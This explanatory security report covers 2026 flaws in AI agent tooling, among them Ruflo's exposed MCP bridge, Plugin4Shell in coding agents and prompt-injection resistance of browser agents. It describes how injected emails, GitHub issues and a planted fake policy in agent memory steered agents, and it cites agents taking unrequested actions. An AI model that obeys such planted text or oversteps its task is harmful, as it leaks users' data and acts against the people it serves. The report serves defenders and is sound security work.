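An older Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-3248, also allowed code execution without a login. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May 2025, about four weeks after the CVE record appeared. Attacks had begun by the time CISA listed it, perhaps well before, so comparing the four weeks with Sysdig's 20 hours doesn't show that attackers became faster.

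*Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), an article for Google's security consultancy Mandiant, cites Mandiant's 2026 report on attacks, in which the mean time-to-exploit was minus seven days.

Time-to-exploit here is the number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack. If attackers use a flaw before a patch exists, the number is negative. Suppose attackers first exploited three flaws at one, three and five days after their patches, and a fourth flaw 37 days before its patch. The mean is (1 + 3 + 5 − 37) / 4 = −7 days, although the patch came first in three of the four cases.

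A few flaws that attackers used secretly for a long time can pull the mean time-to-exploit below zero. Czarniak takes the figure to mean that attackers often exploit vulnerabilities a week before a patch exists, but the mean alone can't establish how often this happens, and a median would help. The figure also leaves out flaws that nobody attacked, since they have no time-to-exploit, and it covers software in general, with no separate number for agents.

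Still, a company needs to be ready for both situations. If an attack starts 20 hours after disclosure, a rule to install critical fixes within a few days is too slow. Blocking outside access to the server is usually much faster than testing a new version, so a team that can't update immediately can do that first to gain some time. If an attack starts before the patch is released, no updating schedule helps, and the server depends on protections already in place, such as a login in front of it, a sandbox and egress control.

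### Ruflo: a fast fix for an open door

Ruflo coordinates groups of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Its agents reach their tools through a server called a bridge, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The bridge provided 233 tools, including one that could run any command.

According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms*, the default settings exposed the bridge, without a login, on every network the machine was connected to. Unless a firewall blocked access, a stranger could run commands in Ruflo's container with a single web request. Ruflo had a list of forbidden commands, but Callahan (2026), in *RufRoot*, a secondary account of the research, reports that Ruflo applied it only in autopilot mode, so requests sent directly to the bridge bypassed it.

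The official CVE record, MITRE's *Ruflo* (2026), gives CVE-2026-59726 the maximum score of 10.0, partly because the damage can spread to systems under another authority. The listed weaknesses include missing authentication, command injection and an overly permissive cross-domain policy. A cross-domain policy controls which websites may communicate with a server through a visitor's browser. If a developer opened a hostile web page, the page might therefore have been able to reach a bridge on the same network, even if a firewall hid that bridge from the internet. The record does not describe such an attack.

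Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, found the flaw and reported it on 30 June 2026. According to its press release, *Noma Labs Discovers Critical Vulnerability in Widely Adopted Open Source AI Agent* (2026), Ruflo produced a comprehensive fix within 24 hours, which Noma then verified. The Hacker News' *Ruflo MCP Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands and Poison AI Memory* (2026) reports that the bridge now accepts connections only from the same machine by default, and that the maintainer added server-side controls to the command tool and a login to the conversation database. Callahan adds that the bridge won't start on a public address without an access token, and that automated tests now check that the old defaults don't return.

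The flaw came partly from a settings file that operators often copy and adapt. An operator who installs version 3.16.3 but keeps an old copy of the file could still have the bridge open to the network. They can check by trying to connect from another machine without a token.

In a note dated 9 July in the CVE record, CISA rated the flaw as easy to exploit automatically but listed no known exploitation. Noma published its findings on 29 July, so the note does not cover any later attacks.

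### Recovering an installation that attackers could reach

Ruflo's agents share AgentDB, a store of learned patterns that influences their later work. Anyone who could run commands through the bridge could also add entries to this store. Callahan describes a demonstration in which Noma's researchers planted a fake compliance policy requiring agents to include a web address of the attacker's choice in every deployment script they wrote. Entries remain in the store after an update, so a company could install the fixed version and still have agents that follow the attacker's policy. Callahan gives no figure for how often the agents followed it.

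SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* calls this a new class of risk, which seems somewhat overstated because altered database records have always survived software updates. It is less familiar for the altered records to be instructions, and for one planted entry to be able to affect every later user's work.

Synack's *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface* summarises security teams' routine response to remote code execution as isolating the system, patching it, replacing exposed credentials, investigating the host and rebuilding where necessary. To recover from the Ruflo flaw, Noma recommends rotating the credentials, reviewing the memory and rebuilding the containers from a clean image. Each step can undo another if done carelessly.

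Before all three steps, the operator should block outside access to the bridge and the database, as The Hacker News recommends. It is also worth copying the container, its logs and the memory store before the later steps, which destroy evidence.

**Credential rotation.** Rotating a key means revoking it and issuing a replacement. This is urgent because the container held the keys for the company's model providers, and an attacker who copied them can use them from anywhere, even after the operator has closed the bridge. The operator should revoke the old keys immediately but install the new ones only in the rebuilt container. If the attacker left a hidden program in the old container, it could read the new keys too. The agents can't work between these two steps, so some operators will be tempted to install the new keys early.

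The providers' usage records can help show whether anyone used the stolen keys. An intruder can delete the command history inside the container, as Noma pointed out, but not the providers' records.

**Memory review.** The operator then compares the memory store with a backup from before the exposure and reads the entries added since. A scan for malicious code would miss an entry like the fake compliance policy, which is plausible, ordinary prose, so the reader has to be someone who knows the company's real policies.

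There may also be no clean backup, because the flaw was in Ruflo's default settings and an installation without a firewall may have been open since its first day. In that case, the safest choice is to empty the store, even though the agents will lose what they had learned. The conversation database needs a similar check, as do the scripts and other files the agents produced during the exposure. Deleting the fake policy does not remove the attacker's address from a script already in use.

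An attacker with command access to Ruflo could plant a program in the application's folder, and an update might leave it there. To remove it, the operator can discard the old container and build a new one from a freshly downloaded image, which is a stored template of the fixed version's files. Rebuilding does not clean the agents' memory, which operators normally keep in separate storage and attach to the new container. Operators therefore have to finish reviewing the memory before the agents restart, or the new container will load any poisoned entries that remain.

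### When a flaw in an ordinary library reaches the agent

Frameworks like these depend on hundreds of ordinary software libraries for tasks such as sending web requests and converting documents. Those libraries have known flaws too, and a scan of an agent's dependencies can find far more than a team can fix in a week. Most scanners report only that a vulnerable version is present. It is much harder to find out whether the flaw affects a particular agent.

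In *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (October 2026), Ji, Wei and colleagues chose 52 cases of known flaws from 49 open-source projects that agents use. For each case, they built a task designed to trigger the flaw and recorded what happened. In 51 cases the flaw had a real effect, such as access to a file outside the permitted folder.

They then traced each effect towards the model. In 32 of the 51 cases (62.7%), the effect was still recognisable in the text the model received, which the researchers call the observation. In 15 cases (29.4%), it entered the tool's result, but the runtime removed it before it reached the model, usually by cutting text or fields. In the remaining four (7.8%), it never appeared in the tool's result. An effect that reaches the observation can influence the agent's next action, but the researchers did not measure how often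 it did.

Ji and colleagues built OSCAR to automate the analysis. It runs the same task with the vulnerable and the repaired versions of the library, keeping everything else the same. It then looks for differences that match what the patch was meant to change, and traces them through the tool's result and the runtime to the model.

On 50 separate test cases, OSCAR detected 27 of the 28 flaws that had an effect and wrongly reported one of the 22 that had none. A simpler method, which checks only whether the agent can reach the vulnerable code, detected all 28 but also wrongly reported 16 of the 22. Without the comparison with the repaired version, OSCAR's false reports rose from one to five. OSCAR was less reliable at determining how far an effect travelled, with 24 of 28 correct.

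The researchers also tried OSCAR on five agent programs, including Goose and OpenCode, which they ran within an open-source research system. A conventional scan of 5,941 dependency entries found vulnerable packages with 303 CVEs. The researchers then checked which vulnerable functions each agent could reach in normal use, and only 25 combinations of a flaw and an agent remained. OSCAR confirmed a real effect in nine of these, and in five of the nine the effect reached the model.

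The nine cases involve five library flaws, because several agents use the same libraries. A team that ran all five agents could remove every confirmed effect by updating five packages, which is a much better starting point than a list of 303 CVEs.

One of the five is in Requests, a widely used Python library for web requests. In OpenCode, the researchers asked for a summary of the latest incident in a company's service system. The vulnerable library selected a stored login for the wrong address and sent it to a server that the researchers controlled. The login also came back in the tool's result, which OpenCode saved in the session record and included in the next request to the model. Updating Requests stops further leaks, but the login remains in the session record and the model provider has received it. The company has to change the login and should delete it from the record, much as a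 Ruflo operator has to clean up after patching.

A flaw can also do damage without leaving any trace in the agent's conversation. In another case, a screenshot tool wrote a file outside its permitted folder, and its result did not show this. Whether a flaw affects what the model reads is therefore a poor measure of severity on its own, since a file in the wrong place can be more dangerous than a strange line in a prompt.

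OSCAR's results are useful for deciding what to repair first, but they don't justify leaving a flaw unrepaired. The researchers arranged the conditions that trigger each flaw, so the nine cases don't show how often those conditions would occur in daily use. OSCAR lacked evidence for some of the other 16, and a different task might still trigger them. Installing an easy update may also take a team less time than building a test to find out whether the update matters.

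Czarniak offers a simple formula for combining such information with a CVSS score. It rates the flaw, the machine and the threat from 0 to 100, and with his sample weights the priority is:

Priority = 0.2 × severity + 0.4 × exposure and data + 0.4 × threat

The first value, severity, is the CVSS score times ten. The second is 100 for an internet-facing system with customer data and 25 for an internal one without sensitive data. The third is 100 if relevant attackers already exploit the flaw and 75 if someone has demonstrated the attack.

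For Ruflo on an internal test machine with nothing sensitive on it, this gives 20 + 10 + 30 = 60. For LangGraph's loading flaw on a public server with customer data, it gives 13.6 + 40 + 30 = 83.6. LangGraph's flaw, with a score of 6.8, would therefore rank above Ruflo's, with a score of 10, which seems right if the test machine is isolated and holds no valuable keys. The company could use OSCAR's findings to adjust the threat value, for example by raising it for a flaw with a confirmed effect in its own agent.

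The weights are only examples. A team should enter LangGraph's injection and loading flaws as a single attack. Czarniak also recommends that companies formally document that they accept the risk whenever they make an exception to a patching deadline.

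## One plugin flaw in four coding agents

A company can meet a patching deadline only if the software's maker releases a patch. Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how coding agents install plugins, affected Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed it. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had not released a fix when the finders published the flaw on 17 September 2026, and Google decided not to fix it.

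The first-hand account is *Plugin4Shell*, a post by AIR, also called Air Security. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a plugin filter, and says in the post that companies using them were not affected.

### What pinning promises

A plugin for a coding agent can contain instructions, scripts and connections to outside tools. The software company Red Hat (2026) warns in its guidance on Claude Code plugins that all of these parts run outside a sandbox with the user's full permissions. A malicious plugin can therefore read the user's files or use their passwords without exploiting any further flaw.

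Agents find plugins through a marketplace, essentially a catalogue file that lists the address of each plugin's code. The code is often in a Git repository that belongs to the plugin's author, who can change it at any time. Without a pin, anyone who reinstalls the plugin gets whatever is on the repository's default branch (its main line of development) at that moment.

Pinning is supposed to prevent this. Git saves each version of a project as a commit and identifies it by a 40-character hash computed from its contents. Somebody reviews one commit, and the marketplace puts its hash in the catalogue entry. Every agent should then install exactly that code, whatever the author does to the repository later. In its Copilot documentation, GitHub recommends pins for installs that are "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves", which change the commit that a branch or tag points to.

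### The missing check

The four agents asked Git for the pinned commit but never checked which commit they had received. A Git branch can have a name that looks like a commit hash, and when a name could refer to either, Git uses the branch. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make Claude Code, Codex or Copilot install different code while the agent reported a clean install of the pinned version. The mix-up happened at a different step in Gemini CLI, which also lacked the check.

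*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web, describes the repair as a single line of code. After the download, the agent uses Git to check which commit is in the folder and stops unless its hash matches the pin. This works for both variants because the check doesn't depend on how the wrong code got there. If the makers had only banned branch names that look like hashes, Gemini CLI's variant would have remained open.

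The check does not protect the download itself. In November 2026 the Git project fixed six other flaws, one of which let an attacker run code while Git was still copying a malicious repository and the repositories nested inside it. Comparing hashes afterwards would be too late to stop that. Help Net Security's *Git fixes six vulnerabilities, including code execution during recursive clones* (2026) reports that the maintainers advise updating Git and any software that includes its own copy.

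To use Plugin4Shell, an attacker has to control the plugin's repository. AIR says an attacker could publish a useful plugin and turn it malicious after review, or take over a repository that people already trust. In AIR's earlier research, a malicious skill it built reached more than 26,000 agents, and repository takeovers affected 925 skills on 134,000 agents. AIR considers the whole attack "proven end to end", although it demonstrated the parts separately. The earlier figures make the attack plausible, but they don't show how many people had a pinned plugin that an attacker could have swapped.

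AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. That is true at most if "vulnerability" means a flaw in code, since attackers had already distributed malicious OpenClaw skills without exploiting one.

### Updates in the background

Users can read a plugin's code before installing it by hand, but Claude Code and Codex update installed plugins in the background by default, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*. When the marketplace changes a pin to a newer version, the agent repeats the unchecked download. This can add the attacker's code to a plugin that the user inspected and installed months ago. Even if the marketplace's reviewer read the new version, neither the reviewer nor the user has seen the code that runs.

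AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim does nothing, but somebody at the marketplace still has to change the pin. An attacker could presumably get it changed by submitting an ordinary update for review.

Switching off background updates lets users control when new code arrives, but it doesn't make the code safer, because a manual update uses the same unchecked download. Switching them off also delays fixes for flaws in the plugins. Updating the agent is better where a fixed version exists. After that, the safety of automatic plugin updates depends mostly on how carefully each pinned version was reviewed.

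Copilot's command-line program has narrower defaults for automatic updates. According to GitHub's documentation, it automatically updates plugins from its built-in marketplace when a session starts in a trusted folder. Users or their administrator have to turn on automatic updates for any marketplace they add themselves. So most Copilot users with plugins from elsewhere will have to start an update themselves before an attacker can reach them this way.

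### Code hosts that block the attack

GitHub blocks branch names that have the form of a commit hash, so the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot fails if the plugin's repository is on GitHub. Bitbucket allows such names, and so does any Git server that a company or an attacker runs with the usual settings.

IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub told the researchers its platform blocks branches and tags that imitate hashes, and that the researchers objected that Copilot also accepts repositories on other hosts. GitHub's own documentation supports the objection, since it includes instructions for adding a marketplace from another Git server, and Copilot's plugin reference allows pins for plugins at any Git address. The block on GitHub limits the attack considerably, but Copilot itself still lacked the check.

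A marketplace could accept only plugins on hosts that refuse hash-like names. AIR notes that this would exclude hosts the agents officially support and wouldn't protect Gemini CLI, whose variant of the flaw doesn't depend on such a name.

### Four makers, three outcomes

AIR found the flaw in May 2026, built working exploits against all four agents and reported it to the makers in June. Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.179 on 16 June and confirmed the fix the next day. Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch Gemini CLI, and AIR verified OpenAI's fix on 12 August. AIR published its findings on 17 September. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), an article on a trade blog, relays this timeline and compares it with what the makers have published.

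| Agent | Outcome | What the maker's public pages contained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179 | Release notes without any mention of the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0 | A changelog entry about verifying pinned plugin versions |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No changelog entry about such a check by 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | Deprecated, no fix planned | Consumer users moved to Google's Antigravity in June |

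The nine release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 cover matters such as dropped connections and scrolling, but don't mention the flaw. Anthropic may have had a good reason to say nothing in June, when the other three agents still had the same flaw and a clear note would have helped attackers. That reason no longer applied once AIR published, but Digital Matters reported on 6 October that it had still found no CVE for the flaw and no advisory from any of the four makers. Scanners that look up only CVEs therefore won't flag a computer with an older version of Claude Code, so administrators have to check version numbers by hand.

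Google advises Gemini CLI users to switch to Antigravity, which lacks the pinning system that the attack exploits. Switching removes the flaw, but also the protection that pinning was meant to provide. Before switching, a company that relied on pins should find out how Antigravity chooses which plugin version to install.

The makers also disagreed over GhostApproval, a flaw that the security company Wiz found in six coding assistants. A malicious repository could contain a file that looked like part of the project but was a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. In Claude Code, the approval prompt showed only the harmless name. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* reports that Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw critical or high and fixed it, and that Amazon and Cursor have CVEs for their products. A flaw shared by several products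 can therefore still be assigned CVEs.

Anthropic did not accept that GhostApproval was a threat, because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. The developers of the GitHub assistant in the IBM tests had argued much the same, but in both cases the user could not see what they were approving. Anthropic still added a warning, and versions from 2.1.173 resolve links to their actual targets. Operators should check what a new version does, since a maker may change the behaviour without accepting that it was a vulnerability.

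### Flaws in the runtime and its defaults

Plugin4Shell does not involve the model, because ordinary code in the runtime downloads the plugins. Novee Security presented five more flaws at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, three in Claude Code and one each in Gemini CLI and Codex. Mynavi News reports that Novee traced them to the software around the model, where certain commands could bypass the protections under default settings.

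The attacks began with instructions hidden in public GitHub issues, much like those in the IBM tests. The models contributed by following the instructions. But the runtime should have blocked the resulting actions, and it is also where the makers could reliably fix the problem.

In Codex, a mistake in the rule for marking files as read-only let an attacker change a file of standing instructions. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describes the effect on a workflow for finding duplicate bug reports, where a malicious file from one agent's run could manipulate a second agent. The Gemini CLI flaw, which has a CVSS score of 10.0, exposed a GitHub credential. An attacker could have used the credential to change Gemini CLI's code and so reach the companies that install it. The Claude Code flaws let an attacker read files, steal keys or run commands. One, CVE-2026-54316,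 was harder to exploit because the attacker also had to misuse an outside service.

The makers fixed all five before Novee published. But Novee also counted more than 100 public repositories with similar configurations, and updating the agent doesn't necessarily change the workflow an operator has built around it. Mynavi News passes on the advice to give each stage of a workflow its own writable folder and to treat files from earlier stages as untrusted. Either measure would probably have stopped the attack on Codex's second agent.

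The hacking contest Pwn2Own tested coding agents in Berlin in 2026. Entries had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use of the agent, and attacks that only manipulate the model were excluded. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three targets, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, although the makers already knew of several of those in Claude Code and Codex.

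Vulnerability policies can draw a similar line. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, showed that text hidden in a code library could lead Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's program without asking the user. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the institute's researchers noted this fell outside both makers' disclosure policies. An operator can't count on an advisory for such attacks and has to plan for them as a lasting risk.

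### When no fix exists

Before changing anything, an operator can do the missing check manually by downloading the pinned commit separately, confirming its hash and comparing its files with the installed plugin. If the files differ without a good explanation, the computer may be compromised. Uninstalling the plugin would not be enough then, and the operator needs to revoke credentials and rebuild the machine, as after the Ruflo flaw.

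**Removal** is the obvious choice for Gemini CLI, which will get no patch for this flaw. On Copilot, an operator can remove only the plugins hosted outside GitHub, since GitHub's block covers the rest.

An organisation can set Copilot's marketplaces centrally, and GitHub's documentation says users cannot then disable those entries or point them elsewhere. If a central entry leaves automatic updates off, they are also turned off for users who had turned them on.

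A stricter method is to copy each reviewed plugin into a repository or folder that the company controls and install it from there. An attacker who controls the original repository then can't change what the agents receive. This should work against both variants of Plugin4Shell in agents that support such installs, but the company has to review and copy every later update, including urgent security fixes.

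The operator can isolate the agent in a virtual machine that holds only the current project, has no long-lived credentials and can contact only approved addresses. The whole agent has to run inside it, because a sandbox for the model's shell commands may not cover a plugin's own scripts, which start with the user's permissions. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, sees the main danger in giving one process untrusted data, the ability to run commands and access to sensitive systems. A virtual machine can remove the access to sensitive systems, but the project's own code remains exposed.

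If Copilot uses plugins only from GitHub, the residual risk from this flaw is small and accepting it is reasonable. Whoever accepts it should record which plugins the decision covers and review the decision if one of them moves to another host. Accepting the risk for Gemini CLI should have an end date, because Google refused to patch this flaw and there is little reason to expect it to fix the next ones.

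### What research has tested

Operators would benefit from knowing which of these measures reduces the risk most. Rashidi's July 2026 review covers 39 papers on the boundary between an agent's decisions and the machine it runs on. Five deal mainly with isolation, six with attempts to break out of it or otherwise misuse it, and six with access permissions. Only one deals mainly with the security of skill and plugin packages. The search probably missed some work on plugins, because its terms included "sandbox" and "access control" but not "plugin" or "marketplace".

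Many of the papers report good results for a single defence. One system checks a policy before every tool call, and a strict policy cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%. Another can undo an agent's actions, and it intercepted every high-risk command in its designers' evaluation. But Rashidi finds that researchers almost never test isolation and access permissions against each other on the same benchmark. An operator who can use only a virtual machine or a strict list of sources therefore has no good measurements for choosing between them.

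The isolation papers have not retested their defences with the kind of determined search for bypasses that Chen and Lin used on denylists. The enforcement methods in the review also assume that the policy contains no mistakes. None of the papers on permissions covers agents that take harmless but unrequested actions, which one study observed at rates of up to 17.1%.

Plugin4Shell most resembles a problem that two of the papers study, in which something changes between a check and the action that relies on it. With Plugin4Shell, a reviewer approves one version of a plugin and the agent later runs another. Rashidi places an earlier Claude Code flaw, CVE-2025-59536, in the same group, because Claude Code could run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project. An agent's maker can test for the Plugin4Shell flaw with little effort by giving the agent a repository in which the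 pinned hash leads to the wrong code and checking that the installation stops. The maker should then keep this check among its automated tests, as OpenClaw did with its reversed test for Telegram usernames.

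## Browser agents: reducing prompt injection that no single patch removes

A single added check stops Plugin4Shell because a commit's hash either matches the pinned hash or doesn't. Prompt injection has no equivalent check, so the makers of browser agents measure how often injections succeed and try to lower that rate.

A browser agent reads web pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser, often while the user is logged in to email or a company's systems. Kim and colleagues consider web agents particularly susceptible to indirect injection and data theft because they process arbitrary content from many sources. Fortune (2025) reported in October that users had already demonstrated injections against the agent in OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, including one that used buttons to secretly copy text to the clipboard. Atlas had a logged-out mode, in which the agent worked without the user's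 account credentials, and a "Watch Mode" to keep users attentive on sensitive sites.

### How OpenAI searches for injections in Atlas

In December 2025, OpenAI gave Atlas a retrained model and stronger safeguards after its own automated attacker had found a new class of injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company finds and repairs such weaknesses. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. The process then runs in a loop:

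1. The attacker writes a candidate injection, such as an email for the user's inbox.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across that text, and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats the simulation several times before it settles on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains the agent to ignore the injections that worked and keep to the user's request. This is adversarial training, and it concentrates on the attacks that the current agent fails to resist.
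5. Developers use the records of successful attacks to improve the monitoring, the safety instructions in the prompt and other safeguards around the model.
6. The attacker starts again on the updated agent.

OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because it can learn from rare and delayed results, and a serious attack may succeed or fail only after many steps. Most earlier automated tests got an agent to produce a certain phrase or make one wrong tool call. OpenAI reports that its attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and has found strategies that neither human testers nor outside reports had described.

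In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email with instructions for the agent in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's resignation to the CEO instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI's attacker has access to the agent's full reasoning, which the company doesn't disclose to users, so it may find some attacks before outsiders do. But OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the update helped. Testing the new model with the same attacker would also overstate its robustness, because the model was trained on that attacker's attacks and other attackers may try different ones. OpenAI can partly correct for this by feeding attacks it observes in real use into the loop.

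The company rolled the new model out to all Atlas users, so unlike OpenClaw's owners, they didn't have to install a patch. It still advises them to use logged-out mode when a task doesn't need an account, to check confirmation requests for purchases and emails, and to give the agent narrow tasks. A broad instruction, such as to deal with all unread mail, makes it easier for a hidden instruction to influence the agent.

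OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Nolan (2025) wrote in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that this raises the question of whether agents can ever operate safely across the open web. The answer depends partly on how often attacks succeed, and Anthropic has published more figures on that.

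### Attack success rates for Claude in the browser

In early tests of its Chrome extension in August 2025, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 23.6% when Claude acted without asking for approval, and 11.2% after adding safeguards. It had changed the system prompt to tell Claude how to handle sensitive data and actions, and had blocked whole categories of websites, including financial services. It had also begun to test classifiers to detect suspicious instructions. The developer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate".

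By November 2025, Anthropic had reduced the attack success rate to about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. This is the share of all attempts that succeeded when a program combining known injection techniques had 100 attempts in each test environment. During training, Anthropic had exposed the model to injections in simulated web pages and rewarded it for refusing to follow them. It had also improved its classifiers, which look for commands hidden in text, images and interface elements, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Anthropic wrote that 1% was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

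The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the browser agent running Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, failed in all 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, describes the attackers in this group of tests as adaptive. They refine their attacks on the test scenarios and get many attempts at each, which is more than most real attackers can do. The Decoder says the near-immunity applies to Anthropic's own software, so a company that builds a different browser agent on the same model shouldn't assume it has the same protection.

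In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), makes the stronger claim that the model is "more resistant". Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so a model can maintain its resistance to injection while getting worse at refusing misuse.

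Anthropic changed the attackers and the scenarios between tests, so the fall from 23.6% to zero is not a like-for-like comparison. The downward direction is still credible, because the later attackers could adapt. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and a success rate from one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another. In results VentureBeat took from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

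Cheaper models can be less resistant to prompt injection than more expensive ones. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it operated graphical interfaces. A company that switches its agent to a cheaper model should therefore repeat its injection tests.

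### What a low rate means over many attempts

A 1% success rate sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634, or about 63%.

A result of zero also leaves some risk. Suppose the true rate is *p* and a tester sees no successes in *n* independent trials. The chance of that is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is just 5%:

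(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, the upper bound on the share of situations where attacks could still succeed would be 3/129, or about 2.3%. More attempts in the same scenarios would show more about those scenarios but little about new ones. To show that fewer than one situation in a thousand is vulnerable, Anthropic would need about 3,000 different scenarios without a successful attack.

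Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks on Opus 4.5 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates for ten and a hundred would be about 38% and 99%. Later attempts probably add less because many of them resemble earlier ones, and a model that resists an approach once will often resist it again.

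Successful attacks also cluster in particular scenarios. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had 200 attempts at each. With extended thinking on and no additional safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, compared with 7.03% for Opus 4.8. If each attempt had independently had the same chance of success, about 27 of the 40 scenarios would have had at least one successful attack, but only 13 did.

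In the computer-use tests, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all in one of 14 scenarios. If each scenario had the same number of attempts, the success rate in that one was about 7.6%. For a company whose work resembles that scenario, a rate closer to 7.6% is a more suitable planning estimate.

The formula can also give too low a result, because an attacker who learns from failures becomes more likely to succeed. The coding test captured only part of this effect. Shade had optimised its attacks on earlier models before Anthropic ran them against Opus 5, so an attacker who optimised against Opus 5 directly might do better.

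Attacks on different users are correlated. An attacker can put one injection on a popular page, where every agent that visits may read it. Since many of those agents run the same model, an injection that works on one will probably work on many others. The average rate of successful attacks may therefore be low even if a large share of users are affected on a few days.

Repeated attempts give defenders a chance to notice an attack. David C recommends logging enough to spot failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an injection before it works. Logging helps less when the attacker practises on their own copy of the agent.

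### Attacks from a public competition

Automated attackers find only some weaknesses, so developers also use human-written attacks. Gray Swan ran a large public competition in which participants tried to inject instructions into AI agents, and Dziemian and colleagues published the results in 2026. Gray Swan then built a benchmark based on the competition with model developers, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

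For the benchmark, participants attacked leading models in 28 new scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. They tried to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making payments. The organisers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

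| Model | Maker | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the others ran on their public services, which may have had some. If anything, this should have favoured Anthropic's competitors. However, Anthropic helps develop the benchmark and chose to publish this comparison.

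The test also replays a fixed set of attacks that people wrote against other models, so it measures how well Opus 5 resists attacks that already exist. Anthropic warns in the same card that fixed datasets can give "a false sense of security", because a model may resist known patterns and still fail against new ones. For earlier models, it also reported results from a live bug bounty, in which people attack the newest model directly. The bounty for Opus 5 was still in preparation when the card appeared.

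### The case against a complete fix, and the reply

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection can ever be fixed as SQL injection was. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases and few had defences. Better defaults became common only after a decade of breaches. He fears that a similar wave of breaches may follow if companies now build language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

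The risk of prompt injection can become small even if a model doesn't perfectly separate commands from data. The published success rate of attacks on browser agents fell from 23.6% to zero in 129 scenarios within a year. People don't perfectly separate commands from data either, and employees fall for fraudulent emails, but companies still let them handle money within limits. OpenAI's stated goal is an agent that users can trust as they would a competent, security-aware colleague.

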